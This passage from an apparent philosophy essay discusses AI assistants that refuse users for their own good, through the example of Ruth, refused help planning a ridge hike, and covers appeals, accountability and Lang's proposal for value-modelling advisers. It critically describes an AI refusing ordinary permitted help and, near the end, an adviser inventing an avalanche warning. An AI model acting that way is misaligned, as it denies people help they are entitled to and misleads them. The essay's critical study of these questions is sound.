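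Arguing with the assistant is a weak form of appeal. Ruth may have more success if she explains that she has walked the route twice with a guide, since this is new information. But OpenAI tells its models that they should generally refuse to argue about how higher-ranking instructions apply to what they are doing. This is reasonable because people who want bomb-making instructions can be very persuasive. So if one of the developer's own rules stopped Ruth, she needs a person to reconsider it.

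OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to settle the difficult ones. Courts make such rulings because somebody brings a case, and the judge has to give that person a decision. But if Ruth submits a feedback form, it might lead to a better rule without anyone replying to her.

It may also matter who replies. Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, describes Jamie, who ends a quarrel with a partner, Kia, by pasting Kia's messages into ChatGPT and sending back its answers. The answers express what Jamie means better than Jamie could have. Battisti thinks Kia might still be unhappy even if Jamie had been open about using ChatGPT, because the value of some acts depends on who performs them. He is writing about couples, and Ruth doesn't expect that sort of intimacy from a software company.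 But if a second chatbot writes the company's apology and nobody at the company has read her complaint, no one has admitted to her that the choice was hers.

A company with hundreds of millions of users can't write personally to everyone it has refused to help with hiking plans, and Ruth's grievance is fairly small. For refusals like hers, it would probably be enough to publish the reason and have a team that must respond publicly to common complaints. If an assistant locked her out of her account or called the police to stop her from leaving home, she should get a reply from someone with the power to put it right.

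Companies should also be careful how they measure complaints, because a satisfaction score would combine Ruth's annoyance at having no plan with her resentment that someone else made the decision. Researchers could separate the two by refusing some people for their own good and others for the sake of rescuers, then asking both groups whether anyone owes them an apology. Neither group would get a plan, so any difference between their answers should come from the reason for the refusal.

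### Advisers that reason with the user

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes an AI adviser that would help people live by their own values. It would interview a user, and perhaps draw on her online activity, to build one model of her as she is and another of the person she wants to be. It would then advise her on how to become more like that person.

This is difficult because people change. Suppose Ruth lost a friend in an avalanche two years ago and told her AI adviser that she wanted to stop taking such risks. Now she asks it to plan a ridge hike and says she never meant to give up the mountains. The adviser may have misunderstood her, or she may have changed her mind. Or she may still want to stop and be making excuses because the weather looks good. If the adviser holds her to what she said before, it may ignore a real change, but if it accepts what she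 says now, it may encourage her to abandon something she still cares about.

Lang proposes that Ruth and the adviser reason together, which he calls "a middle ground between paternalism and docility". The adviser asks what has changed and explains its doubts, and Ruth answers. Both have to justify their claims about her, and a sudden, unexplained change needs more justification than a small one. The adviser can't veto her decisions or coerce her, but it can decline to update its model of her until she supports her claims.

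This is much better than a flat refusal. Ruth gets reasons specific to her, and she can reply to them. Lang also assumes that people will choose to use such advisers, so Ruth has agreed to the questions. But like Kim's conversations between officials and boxers, this approach risks treating a demand as testimony. Lang says that users needn't justify their values, only the claim that their values have changed. Even so, Ruth would have to persuade software that she wants what she says she wants. It need not accept her claim, but it should plan the hike in the meantime.

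Lang also acknowledges that people tend to trust machines too much. If the adviser told Ruth that she was really a cautious person, she might believe it and become one. He suggests that advisers should try to influence their users as little as possible unless a user chooses otherwise.

Reasoning with the adviser gives Ruth an explanation and a chance to dispute it, but it doesn't give her anyone who can answer for the result. If the adviser talks her out of the hike with an avalanche warning it made up, it may discuss the mistake with her for as long as she likes, but she will still have to go to the developer for an apology.
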